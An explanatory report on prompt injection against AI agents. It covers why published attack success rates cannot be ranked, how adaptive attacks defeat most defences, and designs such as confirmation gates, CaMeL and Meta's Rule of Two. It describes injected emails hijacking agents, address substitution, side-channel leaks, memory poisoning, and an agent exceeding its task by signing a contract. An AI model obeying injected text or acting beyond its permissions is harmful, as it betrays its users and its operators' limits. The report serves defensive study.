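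Among Anthropic's models, too, better security did not always come with greater capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, yet it did slightly better on a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder reports that after 15 attempts, attacks had succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. In PromptArmor's test, Opus 5 and the newer Fable 5.2 both scored 10.0%.

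PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it had a reason to look for attacks that work. Its rates don't measure how often a typical malicious email would succeed, but they suggest how much a better model can protect an agent that keeps encountering strong attacks. If each attack had an independent 10% chance of working, ten attacks would give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. At 2.4% per attack, that chance would fall to 22%, though it would still rise with every further attack.

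### Why the published rates cannot be ranked together

Developers and security companies now publish many such percentages, and it is tempting to put them in one table and rank the models. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 alone show why this fails:

| Setting | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, in a restricted environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
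| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The model is the same in every row, but the attack success rate ranges from 0% to 78.6%. The model looks much safer with one attempt and no safeguards than with 200 attempts and safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards changed the outcome in three of them, and the exact percentages mean little.

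Similar models can look very different when they are tested with different numbers of attempts. If each attempt had the same small, independent chance of success, a model with a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts would have a rate of about 24% after 200. Real rates usually rise more slowly, as they did in the best-of-N tests, but rates after 15 and 200 attempts still can't be compared directly.

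The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it counts scenarios or individual attempts. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate for adaptive attacks in coding tasks of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, they failed in almost every scenario. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, attackers would break a scenario about 56% of the time within 200 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent and equally likely to work.

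Attackers who adapt also affect the results. Opus 4.8's 2.09% looks worse than the 0% for Opus 4.6, an older model, in a coding environment. The newer model could be less secure, but it could equally be that Anthropic's attackers had improved or that the coding tasks were different. A developer that keeps strengthening its tests can report worse results even when its models have become more secure.

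OpenAI presents its results as robustness, the share of attacks that a model resists. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% against direct attacks on its instruction hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect injections. The corresponding failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect injections succeeded nearly 300 times as often. The indirect injection score is more relevant for an agent that reads email or web pages.

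GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is also close to the 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 in Gray Swan's test, but this doesn't mean the two models are equally secure, because the companies used different attacks and the Claude figure allows 15 attempts. Results for a single model can vary greatly between tests. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests, 2.0% of the time in Gray Swan's test and 10.0% of the time in PromptArmor's. A developer choosing between models needs results from one test that uses the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards for each model, preferably with tasks and tools like those of the agent they are building.

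## What can be fixed in the model and what must be enforced outside it

A better backbone model lowers the chance that any one attack succeeds, but an attacker can keep trying. Software outside the model can sometimes make an action impossible. An email agent with no tool for sending messages can't forward invoices, even if an attacker fools its model.

### Two defences that stopped every attack

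A test in which no attacks succeed doesn't show which kind of protection produced that result. For *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) built a small agent that could transfer money, send email, delete files and post comments, and tested several defences on 30 hostile and 20 harmless scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something, such as the balance in a simulated ledger.

| Defence | Model proposed the harmful call | Attack succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
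|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Warning in the system message | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 49.2% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Limits on what each call may contain | 49.4% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Confirmation gate | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |

The confirmation gate is ordinary software that lets a high-risk call through only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation. It ignores any claim in the text that the user has agreed. The model proposed the harmful call about half the time, and the gate blocked it every time. The warning also stopped every attack, but only because of how the model behaved. The model often proposed the call but left out the details needed to carry it out. The warning also stopped all the harmless tasks, which makes it impractical.

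Yin then let an attacking program revise its attempts over seven rounds. The keyword filter's failure rate rose to 83.3%, while the warning and the gate still stopped every attack. Yin predicts that a strong enough attack would break the warning but did not find one, so the case for the gate over the warning is based on its design, not on a measured difference. The gate's weakness is that it relies on the platform's records. A similar gate that Yin cites let 8.8% of attacks through when attackers forged 10% of the confirmations.

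### Attackers who know the defence

Most defences act on the model or on the text it reads, and their developers usually test them on fixed sets of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The defences used extra wording in the prompt, further training on attacks, filters that look for attacks, or checks that rely on information the attacker supposedly doesn't have.

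Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add wording to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the standard set of agent tests, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. One hidden check failed 76% of the time against attackers who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against attackers who knew how it worked.

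A low score on a fixed collection is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who can try something new. Surviving an automated attacker is better evidence, but still not enough. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, from a competition with more than 500 participants, collectively succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove that a defence is robust, though a test can show that it is broken.

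These rates do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The researchers were testing whether each defence could fail at all, so they allowed a great deal of computation and gave the attacking program the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The rates also cover only the 12 defences tested, which date from 2025 or earlier.

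Training may still help despite these results. According to Nasr and colleagues, training image classifiers on attacks gave meaningful protection only when developers searched for new attacks during training. Guo and colleagues did this in *IH-Challenge*, and OpenAI does it for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that tries each injection on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attempt. The attacker model found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent's model against the attacks the attacker model found and released the new version to all Atlas users.

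*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### Building around a model that attackers can fool

Developers can instead assume that some attacks will fool the model, and limit what happens next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six designs restricts what the agent can do.

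Least privilege, an old way to limit damage, means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran an AgentDojo agent inside a compartment enforced by seL4, an operating-system kernel built to isolate programs. The compartment alone made little difference. When the agent could still call every function, 48% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52% without the compartment. The system therefore also restricts the agent to the functions that AgentDojo's own solution uses for each task. Real tasks come without a solution, so somebody has to predict which functions the agent will need. An agent can also do harm with a permission its task requires. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill can pay the wrong account.

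David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. So an agent reading a stranger's email should have only the tools that its owner would let the stranger use.

Several of the designs from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues separate reading untrusted text from choosing actions. In the strictest design, the model picks actions from a fixed list and never sees their results. In a looser one, the model commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can change the email's content.

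Another design suits finding this month's invoices among many files. A separate model with no tools reads each file and can only answer yes or no. A malicious file can cause that model to count it as an invoice, but its instructions can't reach the model that writes the email to the accounting department.

Human approval is another safeguard, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that approving each outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or close other routes by which they could leave. An attacker may also be able to influence the description the user approves if the model writes it, so the harness should show the message's actual recipient and contents. SafeKeep asks the model whether a request is unsafe before offering it any tools. Software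 enforces the block, but the model still decides whether to block.

### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines several of these ideas. It grew out of an earlier proposal of Willison's to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The task runs as follows, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*:

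1. A privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends a fixed reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and records that the email came from an untrusted source.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the format of an email address. The interpreter records that this address derives from the untrusted email.
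4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list, the message goes out. If it isn't, the system can ask the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the user's invoices has no effect, because the program has no line that fetches invoices and the quarantined model that reads the email has no tools. A more sophisticated attack might make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original two-model design would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL catches the substitution because its interpreter tracks where the address came from. It would not catch an email that substituted another address on the trusted list.

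CaMeL has stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but it leaves many tasks undone. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its original completion rate at 67%. Later papers ran it again for comparison with their own designs, and *AgentSys* (2026), *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) all measured much lower rates:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
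|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, with GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 30.0% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0% (0 of 629) | 29.9% (29 of 97) |
| *Kairos*, with GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| *Kairos*, with another model | 0.4% | 40.4% |

In the first of these tests, CaMeL completed less than half as many harmless tasks as an agent with no defence. All three papers promote rival systems, so their researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform well, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt it to fit the test. But the results agree closely enough to suggest that CaMeL does make agents less useful.

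Much of that drop in completed tasks appears to come from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on, and roughly twice as many with them off. It also found that separating the two models was generally enough to resist AgentDojo's attacks. But those attacks were not written to exploit CaMeL, so concluding that the policies are unnecessary would repeat the mistake Nasr and colleagues describe. An attacker who knew the checks were off could try to swap the address.

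CaMeL also leaves some attacks possible. It treats the user's request as trusted, so a user who pastes in text from a hostile website may put an attacker's instructions straight into the plan. Information can also leak through side channels, which are indirect signals such as the time a step takes. If a program repeats a harmless web request once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and people who are repeatedly asked for approval get used to clicking yes. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the user's request and the final output for signs of an attack. This may help, but such screens are classifiers, similar to the filters that failed against adaptive attackers.

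### The Rule of Two

Most developers will not build anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, based partly on Willison's warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

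- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

An email agent that reads the whole inbox and sends replies has all three, which makes stealing invoices possible. Its developer could remove A by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict C by letting it send email only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Each option limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent that ignores strangers will miss a new customer's first message.

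Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it does not cover lesser harms such as misinformation in the agent's answers. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, calls the rule a helpful heuristic but says that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). An agent with A and B but no way to send messages could still give its user a false answer based on a hostile document.

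Counting properties per session can also miss attacks when agents have long-term memory. A note that an agent saves while reading the web can carry an attacker's words into a later session that seems to contain no untrusted input.

### Whether anyone expects a permanent fix

The NCSC's David C considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent injection into databases. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and the damage. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

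OpenAI also says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it is more hopeful and expects automated attackers, training and other safeguards to reduce the real-world risk materially. The comparison with scams has since become more apt. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Filters that search for suspicious phrases are poorly suited to finding such attacks.

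Research on models gives reason to expect large reductions in successful attacks. Guo and colleagues made GPT-5-Mini much harder for human attackers to break, and ASIDE marks data in the embeddings, which gives models the distinction between instructions and data that David C says they lack. Neither stopped every attack. Where the premises of the inseparability theorem hold, the model itself cannot guarantee that every attack will fail, though its failure rate could be very low.

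These positions are closer than they sound, since nobody who holds them promises a model that never fails. They differ mostly on how useful a low failure rate is. One failure in a thousand attacks may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies, but probably not for an agent that can empty a bank account, because an attacker can send a thousand emails.

Researchers have so far studied what goes into models more than what agents do. In their review of 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, Hossain and colleagues found that 66% dealt mainly with inputs, including injections and jailbreaks, while four papers (4.7%) dealt mainly with actions, such as misuse of tools. Studies of attacks outnumbered studies of defences by 3.9 to 1. The gap between inputs and actions is partly due to the reviewers giving each paper one primary weakness, so a paper about an injected email that triggers a payment could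 count under inputs. The review also predates several of the systems described above, which appeared in 2026. Even so, four papers is few, given that agents do damage through their actions.

### Who can act on each weakness

Three parties can reduce these risks. The model developer trains the weights, the agent developer builds the harness, and the operator runs the agent and decides what it may access. The table lists the most useful steps for each main weakness. It draws partly on the defences that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list for each stage of a model's life.

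| Weakness | Model developer | Agent developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying untrusted text | Train against attackers that adapt | Keep the text away from the model that chooses actions | Limit data, tools and permissions |
| Trusting text with the wrong label | Train the model to respect labels | Label sources correctly, including in memory | Control who can edit rule files |
| Refusing in chat but acting with tools | Train and test refusals in tool calls | Test the complete agent | Require approval for serious actions |
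| Giving way to repeated jailbreaks | Strengthen refusals | Limit the number of attempts | Watch for and suspend abusive accounts |
| Reproducing memorised text | Remove duplicates from training data | Filter outputs | Check text before publishing it |
| Hidden backdoors | Check the origin of training data | Restrict what any output can trigger | Use signed models and retest after updates |
| Inventing package names | Train the model to make fewer errors | Check names against an approved list | Maintain the list |

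Only the model developer can repair the weights of a closed model. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model takes on part of that job, because a little more training can make the model comply with requests it had been trained to refuse.

Some decisions belong to the operator because nobody else knows what the organisation wants. OpenAI's guide for enterprises describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Renewing would keep the invoices moving, and the supplier and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which the company never asked it to do. Unless the operator has said where the task ends, better training and a correct payment tool can't settle whether the agent should renew.

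The same guide says that when a provider runs the whole agent platform, it takes on much of the responsibility for infrastructure and for keeping customers' data separate. The customer still decides which data the agent may use and which actions need approval. OpenAI sells such platforms and so has an interest in how responsibility is divided, but a provider could hardly make those decisions for every customer.

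### Harm inside permitted output

Enforcement outside the model works best on questions that software can answer exactly, such as whether a recipient is on a list or a payment is under a limit. It works less well for judging whether a paragraph is true or harmful, which software can't do exactly. Yin argues that no general procedure can decide whether an action is dangerous, although software can enforce narrower rules that are written out in full.

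In the email to the boss, every call matches the plan even if a hostile calendar entry has made the schedule wrong. Tallam and Miller describe a document with an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. An agent that summarises the document may repeat the instruction, and a person who trusts the summary may then forward the file, which the agent had no permission to do.

Permissions can't prevent the harm from a jailbroken chatbot, because the harm is in the answer and the chatbot has to be allowed to answer. The provider can train the model to refuse and add a filter, but both will sometimes fail. Permissions also can't stop a chatbot from reproducing a memorised chapter of a novel or making a biased product recommendation, since these are also ordinary text.

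Developers can leave less room for such text by narrowing the output. A model that may answer only yes or no about an invoice can't write a persuasive lie, although its yes may still be wrong. Code can't be narrowed this way. OpenAI's guide suggests letting a coding agent propose a change but not merge it into the finished product, which keeps a hostile instruction in the repository from reaching customers directly. But if a hidden backdoor or a poisoned file has led the model to write a subtle security flaw, the agent is still allowed to propose it, and a reviewer or a test has to find it.
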